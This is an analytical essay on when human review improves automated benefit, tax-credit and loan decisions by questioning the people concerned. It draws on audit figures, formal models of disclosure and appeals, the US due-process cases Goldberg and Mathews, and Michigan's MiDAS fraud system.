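# When human review makes automated eligibility and fraud decisions more accurate by questioning the people concerned

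## What a human reviewer can add to an automated decision

Government agencies and lenders use software to decide who gets a benefit, a tax credit or a loan. An automated decision is one that the software makes from stored data, with no person judging the individual case, such as refusing an application, stopping a payment, making an award or issuing a finding of fraud. The law often gives the person concerned some right to human review, and people defend that right on several grounds, including dignity, accountability and accuracy. Review can improve accuracy because a reviewer can question the person, who may know things that the data do not contain.

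In *Crediting Humans* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025), an interview study of consumer lending, an adviser at a German bank described a man close to retirement who had accepted a severance payment from his employer. His pension would start in exactly ten months, and the severance was easily enough for him and his wife to live on until then. The man could explain this in a sentence, but the bank's rating system had no way to represent it. Its data showed him as having no income, which results in a refusal unless somebody overrules it.

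Facts like these, which the person knows and the decision-maker's data lack, are private information. They become elicited information once someone asks for them in an interview, a call, a letter or a hearing. The severance and the pension are also verifiable, since the employer and the pension office can confirm them. The man might have volunteered all this, but another banker in the study complained that online loan forms have no free-text field for it. *The Value of Context* (Iakovlev and Liang, 2024) bases a formal model on the same contrast between an algorithm's fixed inputs and a conversation that adapts to the individual. Züger and colleagues propose the name "special case handling" for what staff do when they notice that a case falls outside the software's paths and deal with it by hand.

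The evidence comes from 13 interviews with 19 experts and a roundtable, which show that such cases occur but not how often. Human judgment can also be poor. In the same interviews, one adviser described credit officers who turn down a sound customer because another firm in the customer's sector once defaulted. The adviser did not mention anyone questioning the customer.

### The two errors

An eligibility decision can go wrong in two ways. A wrongful denial occurs when an agency refuses or cuts off an eligible person, or finds that an honest person committed fraud. A wrongful award occurs when the agency accepts an ineligible person or keeps paying one.

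These plain names are safer than the statistical ones, because "false negative" has opposite meanings in the two kinds of test that agencies run. A positive result in an eligibility test means that the person is entitled, so a false negative is an entitled person whom the agency turns away. In a fraud test, a positive result means cheating, so a false negative is a cheat who gets through. An honest parent whom a fraud system marks as suspect is therefore a false positive of the fraud test and, if the agency stops the money, also a false negative of the eligibility decision.

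| What happens | Name | In eligibility terms | In fraud-test terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| An eligible, honest person loses out | Wrongful denial | False negative | False positive |
| An ineligible person gets paid | Wrongful award | False positive | False negative, if the person deceived the agency |

The mark only flags a case for inquiry before any final decision. But some agencies suspend payment as soon as a case is flagged, which leaves the honest parent without the money during the inquiry.

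Anyone who claims that questioning people improves accuracy has to count both wrongful denials and wrongful approvals. A reviewer who believed every story would correct all the wrongful denials but also approve everyone who lied.

### Four things a reviewer may do

"Human review" covers at least four activities: correcting a faulty rule, checking other records, rereading the file and asking the person. American health insurance offers good examples of how they differ. In Medicare Advantage, private insurers provide public health cover to older and disabled Americans, and they require advance approval for many treatments. *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), a report by the US health department's Office of Inspector General, examined a random sample of refusals that 15 of the largest insurers issued in the first week of June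 2019. Some refusals came from software and others from insurers' staff.

Several of the refusals came from a bad rule. One insurer denied a walker to a 76-year-old with post-polio syndrome because the patient had received a cane within the past five years, but Medicare's rules contain no such limit. A reviewer who knows the rules can correct this error without talking to the patient. Fixing the cause of an error can also correct many other cases. When another insurer found that its payment system was choosing the wrong taxpayer number for a provider, it reported that the same mistake might have affected 163 other payment requests.

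Other refusals could have been corrected with only a paper review, meaning a second look at the file by someone who does not contact the individual. For example, an insurer turned down a request for Botox to treat incontinence, saying it lacked records of the patient's earlier use of the drug, but the records were in the file.

A reviewer can also check a different set of records. Britain's tax authority, HMRC, uses data matching, which compares two sets of records for discrepancies, to find child benefit claimants who have moved abroad. Before contacting anyone in a 2024 pilot, its staff looked up the matched claimants in payroll data and dropped 12% of the matches because the claimant evidently still had a job in Britain, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026).

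Elicited information comes only from asking the person. If errors fall after an agency adds human reviewers, their questions are therefore not necessarily the cause. For example, in the autumn of 2025, after many eligible families had lost their payments, HMRC brought back a simplified payroll check and also began to let parents confirm their eligibility by telephone without further documents. The National Audit Office gives one combined share for people whom HMRC confirmed as eligible and people whom the payroll check removed, so we cannot tell from it how many families received their payments because of a phone call.

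Asking questions can also cause errors, because each additional question gives people another chance to miss a step. Some insurers in the American sample asked doctors for documents that the insurers did not need or already had, then refused the treatment when the doctors did not reply. These were procedural denials, which are refusals for missing a step, such as an interview or a document, rather than for failing the eligibility rules.

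### What a reversal rate measures

Agencies and their critics most readily quote the reversal rate, the share of reviewed decisions that the reviewer changes. Where review happens only on appeal, this rate can differ greatly from the share of all decisions that are wrong.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 refusals are wrong and that the reviewer judges every appeal correctly. If 40 of the wrongly refused people appeal, along with 10 of the other 900, the reviewer reverses 40 of 50 decisions. The reversal rate is 80%, the error rate is 10%, and 60 wrongful refusals stand because nobody contested them. Now suppose that most of the wrongly refused people are too ill or too confused by the letter to respond, so only 2 of them appeal, along with 48 of the others. The reversal rate drops to 4%, but the error rate in the original decisions is still 10%.

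In general, if *e* is the share of refusals that are wrong, *w* the share of wrongly refused people who appeal and *r* the share of rightly refused people who appeal, a perfect reviewer has a reversal rate of

*ew* / (*ew* + (1 − *e*)*r*).

This equals *e* only when *w* and *r* are the same, which would mean that people with a good case are no more likely to appeal than people with a bad one.

Medicare Advantage allows a rough comparison between appealed refusals and refusals in general. In 2019, patients and doctors appealed 7.5% of refusals, and insurers fully or partly overturned more than 80% of those, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) from KFF, an American health-policy research organisation. The HHS Office of Inspector General sampled refusals whether or not anyone had appealed, and estimated that 13%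 met Medicare's coverage rules. KFF's figures cover all insurers over a year and the Inspector General's cover 15 insurers over a week, but that difference is far too small to explain the gap between 80% and 13%. Multiplying KFF's two figures gives about 6 overturned refusals in every 100. If the sources are comparable, appeals corrected at most about half of the wrong refusals.

The 13% figure misses errors that only questioning could reveal. The physicians who judged the refusals worked from medical records that the insurers supplied. If a patient qualified because of a fact that nobody had written down, the physicians would have had to count the refusal as correct.

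The selection problem is clearer in newer figures. In June 2024, Medicare Advantage insurers refused 12% of requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) found that patients and doctors appealed 18% of the refusals and won 95% of those appeals. If every reversal corrected an error, at least about 17% of all refusals were wrong. But 82% were never appealed, so based on the appeal figures alone, the true share could be anywhere from about 17% to 99%.

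A reversal does not always mean that the first decision was a mistake given the information available at the time. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that in 2025 insurers overturned 67% of appealed refusals in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid managed care and 43% in the federal insurance marketplace. KFF notes that high rates may reflect bad refusals or paperwork missing from the original request. The design of the appeal may also affect the rates. In Medicare Advantage, any refusal the insurer upholds goes automatically to an independent reviewer, which gives the insurer a reason to look harder at the first appeal.

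### Samples and experiments

Drawing cases at random and establishing the truth about each one avoids selection bias. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) does this every year. DWP's *Background Information and Methodology Note* (2026) explains that, for the latest estimates, reviewers checked 13,043 randomly chosen claims, in most cases by telephoning the claimant and asking detailed questions. Unlike the American measure, this one therefore includes information obtained by questioning claimants. DWP's *Fraud and error in the benefit system* (2026) estimates that fraud and error led to overpayments of 3.2% of benefit spending, and that official error led to underpayments of 0.4%.

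However, DWP samples only claims in payment. Suppose 1,000 people apply, and the agency accepts 800, 40 of them wrongly, and refuses 200, 60 of them wrongly. Reviewers who check all 800 accepted claims will find an error rate of 5%. They would find the same rate if the agency had wrongly refused nobody, or all 200. Such a sample can include people who get too little, but not people who wrongly get nothing.

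DWP acknowledges the gap and estimates its size. For Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit, it calculates that underpayments would rise by £8.4 million if refused claims had the same error rate as claims in payment, and by £304.8 million if every refused claimant appealed and won as often as actual appellants do. DWP rightly calls the second assumption an extreme worst case, since people who appeal are not typical of people who are refused. But the first assumption applies the error rate for accepted claims to refused ones, and there is no particular reason to expect the two rates to match. The estimates differ by a factor of 36, and only checking a sample of refused claims could narrow the range.

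DWP's fraud estimate, though based on interviews, also includes some people who merely failed to respond. When a claimant stops responding to the review or fails to send evidence, DWP ends the claim and assumes fraud. Some of these claimants later provide the evidence. After DWP began checking it and withdrawing the assumption of fraud where the evidence held up, its estimate of Universal Credit fraud for the year ending in 2025 fell by £130 million.

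The United States reviews a sample of refusals in its food-assistance programme, SNAP. *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates*, from FNS, the federal agency that oversees the programme, found that in fiscal year 2023, 44.5% of cases where a state had denied, ended or suspended benefits contained an error of some kind, and the decision itself was inaccurate in 17%. The first figure includes errors such as an unclear notice, which counts even when the refusal was correct, as the New Mexico Health Care Authority's *SNAP Performance Report* explains. The second may understate how often eligible people were turned away, because reviewers judge the agency's action. A household that lost its benefits for missing an interview can count as a correct refusal even if its income would have qualified it.

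None of these measures isolates the effect of asking. That requires a randomised comparison, in which cases are assigned by chance to a paper review or to the same review plus a conversation, and a further check establishes the truth in the same way for both groups. The rules, records and files are then alike on average, so a difference in errors is due to the conversation. However, randomisation provides this kind of evidence only about the step that was randomised. The National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error* reports that a machine-learning model for advance payments of Universal Credit was about three times as good at identifying fraud risk as a randomised control sample. This is evidence about whom to investigate, but it doesn't show whether the investigators then separated the honest from the dishonest, or whether talking to them helped.

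It also matters who made the original decision. Software produced the fraud findings in Michigan's unemployment insurance and the debts in Australia's Robodebt scheme, and it runs much of the process in American tax-credit audits by post. In Britain's child benefit checks, data matching flagged cases and HMRC suspended payments based on those flags. In the food-assistance interviews in Oregon, Utah and Los Angeles, and the oral hearings in British disability appeals, human officials make the decisions, with varying amounts of contact with the claimant. Evidence from these interviews and hearings can show what contact adds to a decision made on paper, but it may not fully apply to software, which can misjudge different people than a caseworker would.

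## The formal and legal arguments for hearing the person

A reviewer who talks to a claimant learns far fewer facts than a computer can store, but can choose which facts to ask about for each claimant. Iakovlev and Liang model the trade-off between that choice and the computer's extra data. Their main result favours the computer, so the case for questioning people depends on whether decisions about benefits, taxes and loans fit the model's assumptions.

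### A few chosen facts or many fixed ones

The model describes each person by *n* yes-or-no facts, called covariates, and by a "type" *y*, which is whatever the evaluator wants to know, such as how ill a patient is. The type is a function of the covariates, *y* = *f*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ). Some covariates are standard, such as a patient's symptoms and test results. Every evaluator has these, and people may understand how they relate to the type. The rest are nonstandard, such as a patient's finances, religious practices or sleep data from a watch. These may matter a great deal, but nobody knows in advance which ones affect the type or in which direction.

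The algorithm receives a large share of the nonstandard covariates, the same ones for everybody. The human can take in only a smaller share, but may learn different facts about different people, such as one person's sleep and another's debts. Each evaluator then correctly estimates the person's type given the facts it has, by averaging over everyone who shares them. Iakovlev and Liang assume an ideal conversation, in which the human learns exactly the facts that help the person most, rather than modeling how a conversation would go. The value of context is what the person gains from this ideal conversation, compared with an evaluation that uses only the standard covariates.

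That gain can be large. Suppose a job applicant has an arrest record, a standard covariate, and its meaning depends entirely on one of 99 nonstandard facts, such as whether the applicant is an environmental activist. If the applicant can reveal that one fact, the evaluation changes from the average to the correct value.

But the applicant has to know which of the 99 facts to reveal, and Iakovlev and Liang assume that people don't. As far as applicants can tell, every nonstandard fact is as likely to matter as any other, and as likely to hurt as to help. Iakovlev and Liang also assume that a longer list of covariates doesn't make people more predictable overall. Their reason is that credit-scoring and medical algorithms use millions of inputs and still leave a lot of uncertainty. Under these two assumptions, they prove that the expected value of context falls to zero as the number of covariates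 grows.

A small case with two nonstandard facts and no standard ones shows why. There are four kinds of people, and each kind has a type of 0 or 1 with equal probability. Someone who wants a high evaluation can reveal one fact or none. An evaluator who hears nothing averages over all four kinds, and one who hears a fact averages over the two kinds that share it. If the person always gets the highest of the three possible evaluations, the expected evaluation rises from 0.5 to about 0.66.

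If there are 20 facts and the human evaluator can learn ten, the person has more than 600,000 selections to choose from. After hearing ten facts, the evaluator is still averaging over 1,024 kinds of people, and averages of that many independent types all lie close to 0.5. A standard bound on the largest of many random averages puts the gain at no more than about 0.08. With 40 facts, of which the evaluator learns 20, the gain is below 0.004. As facts are added, the number of possible selections grows exponentially, but the best of many draws improves only with the square root of the logarithm of their number. The spread of the averages shrinks exponentially, so the gain shrinks too.

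Since the chosen facts add so little, the evaluator with more facts is better if the person benefits from accuracy. If the human learns 10% of the covariates and the algorithm has 90%, the algorithm is better when there are at least 14 covariates, given a fairly weak condition on the person's preferences. This is less dramatic than it sounds, because with 14 covariates and rounding down, the human learns one fact and the algorithm has twelve.

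The result reverses for people who dislike risk, such as a worker whose wage will equal the evaluation. They should prefer the human evaluator, even if the conversation goes as badly as it can, because a less informed evaluator gives everyone something closer to the average. That may be a good reason to want a human, but it isn't evidence that humans are more accurate.

### Why eligibility rules are different

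The theorem depends on people's ignorance about which facts count, and Iakovlev and Liang identify two situations where its conclusion can fail. One is when so few facts are relevant that the human can learn all of them. If a job candidate's ability depends on only ten nonstandard facts and an interview can cover all ten, context may be worth a lot. The other is when the person already knows that a particular fact matters. A patient who lived near Chernobyl in 1986 knows to mention it to a doctor examining their thyroid.

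Eligibility rules seem to fit both exceptions. A benefit might go to people who live in the country, earn less than a set amount and have a child at home. The agency publishes these three criteria, and they decide the claim. If the agency's data lack one of the three facts, a single answer from the claimant can turn a refusal into an award. A thousand other variables, such as phone records or shopping habits, could at best help the agency guess that answer.

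The model also leaves out a common-sense reason for questioning the person concerned, because it assumes that every fact the algorithm holds is true. An agency's record can be false, and that person may immediately spot a mistake that more records wouldn't necessarily expose.

The argument fits disability benefits less well. American disability insurance asks whether an impairment leaves someone unable to do any substantial work, considering their age, education and work experience. The law lists these factors but doesn't specify how to weigh a bad back, ten years of schooling and a career in farming together. The argument fits lending and fraud prediction even less well, because there is no published list and the lender or agency is estimating an unknown function from past cases. Even there, a person can see why a fact matters without a published rule, as the German bank customer did with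 his coming pension.

The claimant does not need to know which facts count, as long as the reviewer knows the rules and can ask for the right facts. If neither of them knows, the reviewer collects more or less arbitrary facts about the claimant's life, and the theorem applies in full.

These exceptions don't necessarily favour a human, though. If three facts decide a claim, the agency can ask for them on a form. A conversation is better than a form when the answer to one question determines what to ask next, or when the form's designers never thought of the decisive fact.

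### Who comes forward

A reviewer who has to question everyone will spend most of the time on people whose refusals were correct. Shavell (1995), in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, explains why a legal system might let the losing party decide whether to appeal, instead of having the higher court pick cases to reopen. Litigants have information about whether the court got their case wrong. If those who know of an error appeal and the others don't, the higher court can correct mistakes while reviewing only a fraction of the cases. This may cost less than improving the original procedure, which would add expense to every case.

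Schwartz, in *A Comment on "The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction"* (1995), objected that the argument treats judges as automatons. If only people with good cases appeal, a judge who realises this can find for every appellant without reading the file. People with bad cases will then appeal too, and the judge can no longer infer anything from the fact of an appeal. The original article's brief answer was that procedural rules should forbid judges to draw conclusions from the mere fact of an appeal, but Schwartz replied that a rational judge would have no reason to obey. Shavell, in *Reply to a Comment on The Appeals Process* (1996), traced the criticisms to the assumption that appeal judges consider only what happened at trial, and did not see the criticisms as a problem.

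The objection seems weaker for benefit reviews than in theory. A reviewer usually has to record why a claimant meets the rules, and the fact that she appealed doesn't count as a reason. Schwartz also pointed out that courts can't charge more for bad appeals, since they can't tell which ones are bad. But when the decisive fact can be verified, a bad appeal is harder to make anyway. An ineligible parent, for example, would have to forge a school letter that an eligible parent already has.

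The more serious difficulty is that people have to know the decision was wrong. A litigant has sat through a trial and usually has a lawyer. Someone who receives a letter saying they are "not eligible" may simply believe it. As the appeal figures from American health insurance showed, a large majority of people who are refused never contest the decision.

Self-selection can also be useful even when it is imprecise. About three-quarters of appeals in the United States fail, according to Shavell's *On the Design of the Appeals Process* (2010). If trial courts are wrong in fewer than a quarter of all cases, errors are still more common among appealed cases than among cases in general. To deal with the appeals that would fail, Shavell proposes a cheap preliminary review, in which the court decides whether to hear the appeal in full. In his numerical example, a full appeal costs society $100,000,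 a preliminary review costs $20,000 and a reversal is worth $250,000. The preliminary review shows whether the appeal has a 10% or a 90% chance of success.

On these numbers, a case that goes straight to a full appeal needs a 40% chance of success to be worth its cost. With the preliminary look, a case is worth pursuing from a chance of about 23%, and going straight to a full appeal is better only above about 69%. A benefits agency could use a short telephone call in the same way before deciding whether to hold a hearing. The call would make it worthwhile to look at cases too weak to justify going straight to a hearing.

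### What silence means

People who come forward must still decide what to tell the reviewer. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) contains an argument that they will end up telling everything. In its example, a salesman has several pieces of data about a product. He can hide any of them but cannot lie, perhaps because the law forbids it. The buyer assumes that anything he hides is bad, so hiding it gains him nothing.

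The same reasoning applies to a means-tested benefit. Suppose four claimants earn £100, £200, £300 and £400 a week, and the benefit is higher for people who earn less. If all four say nothing, the agency will assume the average of £250, so the two lowest earners do better by showing their payslips. The agency then knows that anyone still silent earns £300 or £400 and assumes £350, so the person on £300 shows a payslip too. Only the highest earner is left, and the agency can infer from that person's silence that they earn £400.

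Milgrom's result requires that communication takes no money or effort and that the buyer can tell when the salesman is holding something back. Claimants must also know which facts they have and whether those facts help or hurt their case. If all this were true, an agency could announce the rules, wait for the evidence and refuse everyone who sent none, and it would hardly need to question anyone. Iakovlev and Liang consider the opposite case, in which people don't know how the evaluator uses the facts. All the facts then look alike to them, and their choice of what to reveal carries no information.

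A claimant may leave out a tenancy agreement because it would show a partner living at the address, or because nobody told them it was relevant. The two omissions look the same in the file. An agency that treats both as evidence against the claimant will wrongly deny those who were never told. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions made this kind of inference when it assumed that claimants who stopped responding to its checks were committing fraud.

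Milgrom also considers a buyer who can absorb only a few pieces of data. The salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those reported. A short appeal letter works in much the same way. A reviewer who can ask questions can learn about more than the claimant's best points, which helps to catch ineligible people. The reviewer can also ask about things that an honest claimant didn't think to mention.

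### A worked example

Suppose an agency's software is about to refuse 1,000 claims, and 300 of the claimants are eligible. A reviewer first tries to contact all 1,000. The reviewer reaches 80% of the eligible claimants, which is 240 people, and 90% of those can prove their eligibility. The review therefore prevents 216 wrongful denials. Of the 700 ineligible claimants, 35 persuade the reviewer that they are eligible, which adds 35 wrongful awards.

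If the reviewer reaches only 40% of the eligible claimants, perhaps because letters go to old addresses, 120 of them get to talk and 108 prove their case. Assume that 35 ineligible people still succeed. That number might fall too, but someone trying to cheat has good reason to answer the phone.

| | No review | 80% reached | 40% reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful denials | 300 | 84 | 192 |
| Wrongful awards | 0 | 35 | 35 |
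| All errors | 300 | 119 | 227 |

The reviewer judges people equally well in both cases, but the review removes 181 errors in one and only 73 in the other. Most of the remaining wrongful denials also involve people the reviewer never spoke to. Even when the reviewer reaches 80% of people, this is true of 60 of the 84.

In the same example, a claimant's failure to prove eligibility is evidence against them, but much weaker evidence when the agency has trouble reaching people. Before the review, 30% of the claimants were eligible. Among those the agency still refuses afterwards, about 11% are eligible if the reviewer reached 80% of the claimants, and about 22% if the reviewer reached 40%.

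Whether the review is worthwhile depends on what the errors cost. Let *D* be the cost of a wrongful denial, *A* the cost of a wrongful award and *c* the cost of review per claim, including failed attempts to reach people. Let *e* be the share of claimants who are eligible, *h* the share of those whom the reviewer reaches, *p* the share of those reached who can prove it, and *q* the share of ineligible claimants who persuade the reviewer. Review is worthwhile when

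*ehpD* > (1 − *e*)*qA* + *c*.

If the agency reaches 80% of people, this becomes 0.216*D* > 0.035*A* + *c*, and if it reaches 40%, 0.108*D* > 0.035*A* + *c*. If both kinds of error cost £2,000, the agency can spend up to £362 per claim on review at 80%, but only £146 at 40%. If a wrongful award is five times as bad as a wrongful denial, review can still be worthwhile at 80% if it is cheap, but at 40% it does more harm than good even if it is free.

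The result also depends on how often the software is wrong. Suppose only 30 of the 1,000 claimants are eligible and everything else stays the same as in the 80% case. The review then prevents about 22 wrongful denials and adds about 49 wrongful awards. If the reviewer reaches 80% of eligible people, at least 6.5% of the refusals must be wrong for the review to reduce total errors. If the reviewer reaches 40%, the threshold is 12.2%. Self-selection can help by raising the share of errors among the reviewed cases.

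These figures could overstate the benefit of questioning for two reasons. First, some of the 216 people might have had the proof in their files already, in which case a paper review would have found it. If that is true of 100 of them, the conversation adds only 116 corrections. Second, people who miss the call in the example are no worse off than before, because the agency was about to refuse them anyway. If an agency makes a conversation compulsory for everyone, some eligible people it would otherwise have paid will miss it and not be paid.

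### The American due-process cases

Long before software made such decisions, American courts compared hearing people in person with hearing them in writing. Officials made the decisions either way. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), New York City residents challenged how officials cut off their welfare payments. One resident, Juan DeJesus, lost his payments for refusing drug counselling and maintained that he didn't use drugs. Another, Altagracia Guzman, feared losing hers for not helping the city sue her estranged husband, and argued that the policy didn't apply to her circumstances.

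Under the city's existing procedure, a caseworker with doubts had to discuss them with the recipient first. If the caseworker and a supervisor still wanted to end the payments, the recipient received a letter with the reasons and had seven days to ask for a review by a higher official. The recipient could send that official a written statement but could not appear in person. A full hearing was available only after the payments had stopped.

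The U.S. Supreme Court held that the Constitution's guarantee of due process entitles welfare recipients to speak to the person who decides their case before they lose their income. Much of its reasoning concerns accuracy. The court said that most recipients lacked the education to write effectively and couldn't pay for help. A person writing a statement also can't see which points the official finds important and adjust the argument to address them. When the decision depends on whether a person is telling the truth, the court considered written statements wholly unsatisfactory.

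The recipients had already spoken with a caseworker. The court thought that the letter and this meeting were probably the best way to tell people what the doubts were. But the caseworker had usually gathered the evidence against the recipient, and the court did not think it safe to rely on the caseworker to present the recipient's side. What people say when questioned is of little use if it never reaches the decision-maker, or does so only through someone who has already taken a position.

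The court did not say whether written statements would be enough when nobody disputes the facts, and it said the hearing could be informal. It also accepted that the agency would pay some ineligible people while they waited for a hearing and would probably never get the money back. Justice Black, dissenting, objected that the government would have to keep paying people even when their claims were deliberately fraudulent.

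That cost is larger than in the worked example, which counts only the 35 ineligible people who persuade the reviewer. If payments continue until a hearing, and all 1,000 people ask for one and wait a month, all 700 ineligible people receive an extra month's money, including the 665 who lose. The majority thought that prompt hearings could keep the expense down, and that the harm to an eligible person with nothing to live on mattered more, which amounts to giving *D* a very high value in the break-even condition.

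Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the court decided a similar case the other way. The Social Security Administration's *SSR 76-23c* (1976) reprints the decision. George Eldridge had received disability insurance since 1968 for chronic anxiety and back strain. In 1972 he said in a questionnaire that his condition had not improved. The state agency got reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, and told him that it thought his disability had ended. He wrote back that he had arthritis of the spine, not a strained back, and that the agency already had enough evidence. It stopped his benefits without a hearing, although he could have had one afterwards.

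The court set out a test that American judges still use. They weigh the private interest at stake; the risk of error under the existing procedure, together with the probable value of additional safeguards; and the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards. These factors correspond roughly to the terms of the break-even condition. The private interest is *D*, the value of an additional safeguard depends on how many errors it would correct, and the government's interest includes both *c* and the payments to ineligible people. But the court said that financial cost alone could not settle the question, and it gave substantial weight to the judgment of the officials who had designed the procedure.

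On the private interest, the court reasoned that disability insurance does not depend on financial need, so people who lost it were less likely to be destitute than people who lost welfare. It acknowledged that the hardship could still be serious, because a final decision after a hearing took more than a year.

The court concluded that an oral hearing before benefits were cut off would add little to accuracy, because disability decisions mostly depended on reports by doctors who had examined the person. Doctors can express themselves in writing, and X-rays and laboratory results are easier to present on paper than aloud. Welfare decisions, by contrast, could involve all sorts of information and often depended on whether the recipient was believable. The disability questionnaire also told people what the agency needed to know, and before a final decision they could have a representative look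 at the medical evidence and could send a reply.

The argument is sound if the decisive facts are in the medical reports, but less convincing for facts a doctor might not record, such as how long someone can sit before the pain becomes unbearable or what they actually did in their last job. The court thought that people could describe their education and work experience well enough in writing. It conceded that credibility might matter in some disability cases, but said that due process depends on "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions". That is a reasonable way to design a procedure for everyone. However, private information often matters because a case is exceptional, and a procedure that works well on average can consistently fail the same unusual people.

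The agency also generally relied on written communication when it investigated whether someone had gone back to work. But for certain types of work, including self-employment and farming, the local office interviewed the person before it ruled. The decision attributes these interviews to the nature of the inquiry. One likely reason is that a self-employed farmer has no employer who can report hours and wages, so the agency has to ask the farmer.

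The parties in *Mathews* also argued about reversal rates. Eldridge's supporters pointed out that 58.6% of appealed reconsideration decisions were overturned. The court replied that the rate should be measured across all terminations, of which 12.2% were eventually reversed. About three-quarters of those reversals came at the reconsideration stage, where the typical wait was only two months. Without these reversals, the rate was 3.3%. However, both of the court's figures count every uncontested decision as correct.

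The court also distrusted the reversal rates because people could submit new evidence at any stage, and 30% to 40% of appealed cases involved a fresh medical examination. A reversal might therefore reflect new evidence rather than a mistake by the first official. This is a fair defence of the official, but it doesn't settle whether earlier questioning would have helped. A conversation might have prevented the error if the claimant could have mentioned the new evidence at the start, but not if the evidence was a new X-ray or the claimant's health had changed during the long wait. The reversal rates don't distinguish between these possibilities.

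### The right to express a view in data-protection law

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), as adopted in 2016, restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. It allows them when they are necessary for a contract, when the person explicitly consents, or when EU or national law authorises them. In the contract and consent cases, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. When a law authorises the decision, that law must contain suitable safeguards, but Article 22 doesn't list them. A loan applicant can therefore often rely on the article itself, while a benefit claimant may have to look to national legislation for the right to be heard.

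The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU. In June 2025 Parliament passed the Data (Use and Access) Act, which replaces Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. They require organisations that make significant decisions without meaningful human involvement to give people information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

Both texts give people a right to speak, but neither requires a reviewer to ask them anything. An organisation could plausibly comply by letting people express their views in a text box on a website and having an employee read them. That would help someone like the German bank customer, who could explain his own situation, but it would do much less for a claimant who does not know which fact the agency lacks and so may not mention it.

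## Michigan's automated fraud findings and Australia's Robodebt

From October 2013 to August 2015, people whom Michigan suspected of unemployment fraud could respond before the state reached a finding, but only through a short form that many never saw. The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) picked out suspicious claims, sent the forms, issued fraud findings and started collecting the money. The state later reviewed these findings and published separate results for cases that software had decided and cases in which staff had played some part. Australia's Robodebt scheme allows a different comparison, because its automated procedure replaced one in which officials had contacted people and their employers.

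### How MiDAS made a fraud finding

In Michigan, fraud means that a claimant received too much money because of a deliberate false statement or omission. Much of what we know about how MiDAS tested for this comes from a lawsuit by five former claimants, especially the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class*. MiDAS began with data matching, comparing the wages employers reported for each quarter with the benefits the same people had drawn. The state's Unemployment Insurance Agency asked employers to itemise the wages for each of the quarter's 13 weeks. If an employer didn't, MiDAS divided the total by 13 and assigned an equal amount to every week, a method known as income spreading.

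Kevin Grifka, one of the claimants who sued the state, earned $9,407.13 in 2015 before losing his job in early February. According to Undark's *Government’s Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges*, the agency divided this by 13 and claimed that he had earned $723.62 a week for the whole quarter, including the weeks when he was out of work. Income spreading gives the right answer when pay is steady all quarter, but it goes wrong for people who claim unemployment insurance, because their pay has suddenly stopped.

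A disagreement about why a job had ended could also lead to a fraud finding. Carmelita Colvin's employer at a cleaning company reported that Colvin had quit, while Colvin understood that the company had suspended her and then let her go. Her lawyer told Undark that the agency had programmed the system to assume that the employer was right. The useful answers came from questioning the employer as well as Colvin. When the employer finally testified at a hearing in late 2019, she acknowledged relying on second-hand accounts from two other workers. A judge dismissed the case soon afterwards, nearly six years after the accusation.

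After MiDAS flagged a case, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. People who dealt with the agency online had 10 days to answer, and people who used the post had 14. If no answer arrived in time, the agency's rules required a finding of deliberate fraud. If one did arrive, a "logic tree" of fixed if-then rules turned it into a finding. The program could not assess whether someone had meant to deceive.

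The penalty was twice the overpayment if that was under $500 and four times otherwise, with interest of 1% a month. Patti Jo Cahoo, another claimant who sued, got a demand for $7,095 in benefits and a $28,380 penalty. People who did not appeal within 30 days could lose their tax refunds and part of their wages.

### Why the questionnaire elicited so little

Many claimants never saw the form. MiDAS reviewed six years of claims, so some of the people it flagged had stopped drawing benefits long before and had little reason to check their online accounts. Those who had chosen electronic contact received a generic email that told them to check their account but did not mention fraud. The others were sent a letter at their last address on file, and the system kept sending letters there even after the post office returned them as undeliverable.

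Better delivery would not have reached everyone. Cahoo admitted regularly deleting the agency's emails, and according to the court record, someone checked her account 22 times between the questionnaire and the finding.

The form was also badly designed for finding out what had happened. The first question asked whether the claimant had intentionally given false information to get benefits. Honest people and most liars would both answer no, so the answer did little to tell them apart. The second question asked why claimants believed they had been entitled to benefits, and offered seven reasons and "other". Anyone who chose "I needed the money" got a fraud finding, even after answering no to the first question. So did anyone who said that somebody else had filed or certified the claim for them.

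Neither question was about the facts in dispute. Grifka could have said in one line which weeks he had worked, and his employer could have verified that, unlike a denial of bad intent.

According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motions by FAST Enterprises LLC and CSG Government*, the agency's previous questionnaire gave people facts about the accusation and warned them that silence would lead to a fraud finding, but the new one did neither. CSG, a consulting firm, had advised the agency to explain the employer's evidence and the possible penalties on the form, and to offer fewer answers that led to a finding of no fraud. The new form used multiple-choice answers that software could easily process.

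CSG suggested that MiDAS produce a recommendation for an examiner to review. But the examiner would have needed a manager's approval to override it, which would have made agreeing with the software easier than disagreeing.

Some people received fraud findings even though they had given the agency the right information. Nathan Gazza faxed his form to the agency, whose scanning system stored it where MiDAS could not read it. A judge reversed the fraud finding because the agency had never processed his answers. Robert Kester had accurately reported that he quit his job, less than two months before MiDAS went live, and still received a fraud finding. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* describes both cases and links similar ones to records that the agency lost when it moved data from its old computer. The agency would not have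 needed to question these claimants again if someone had found and read what they had already sent.

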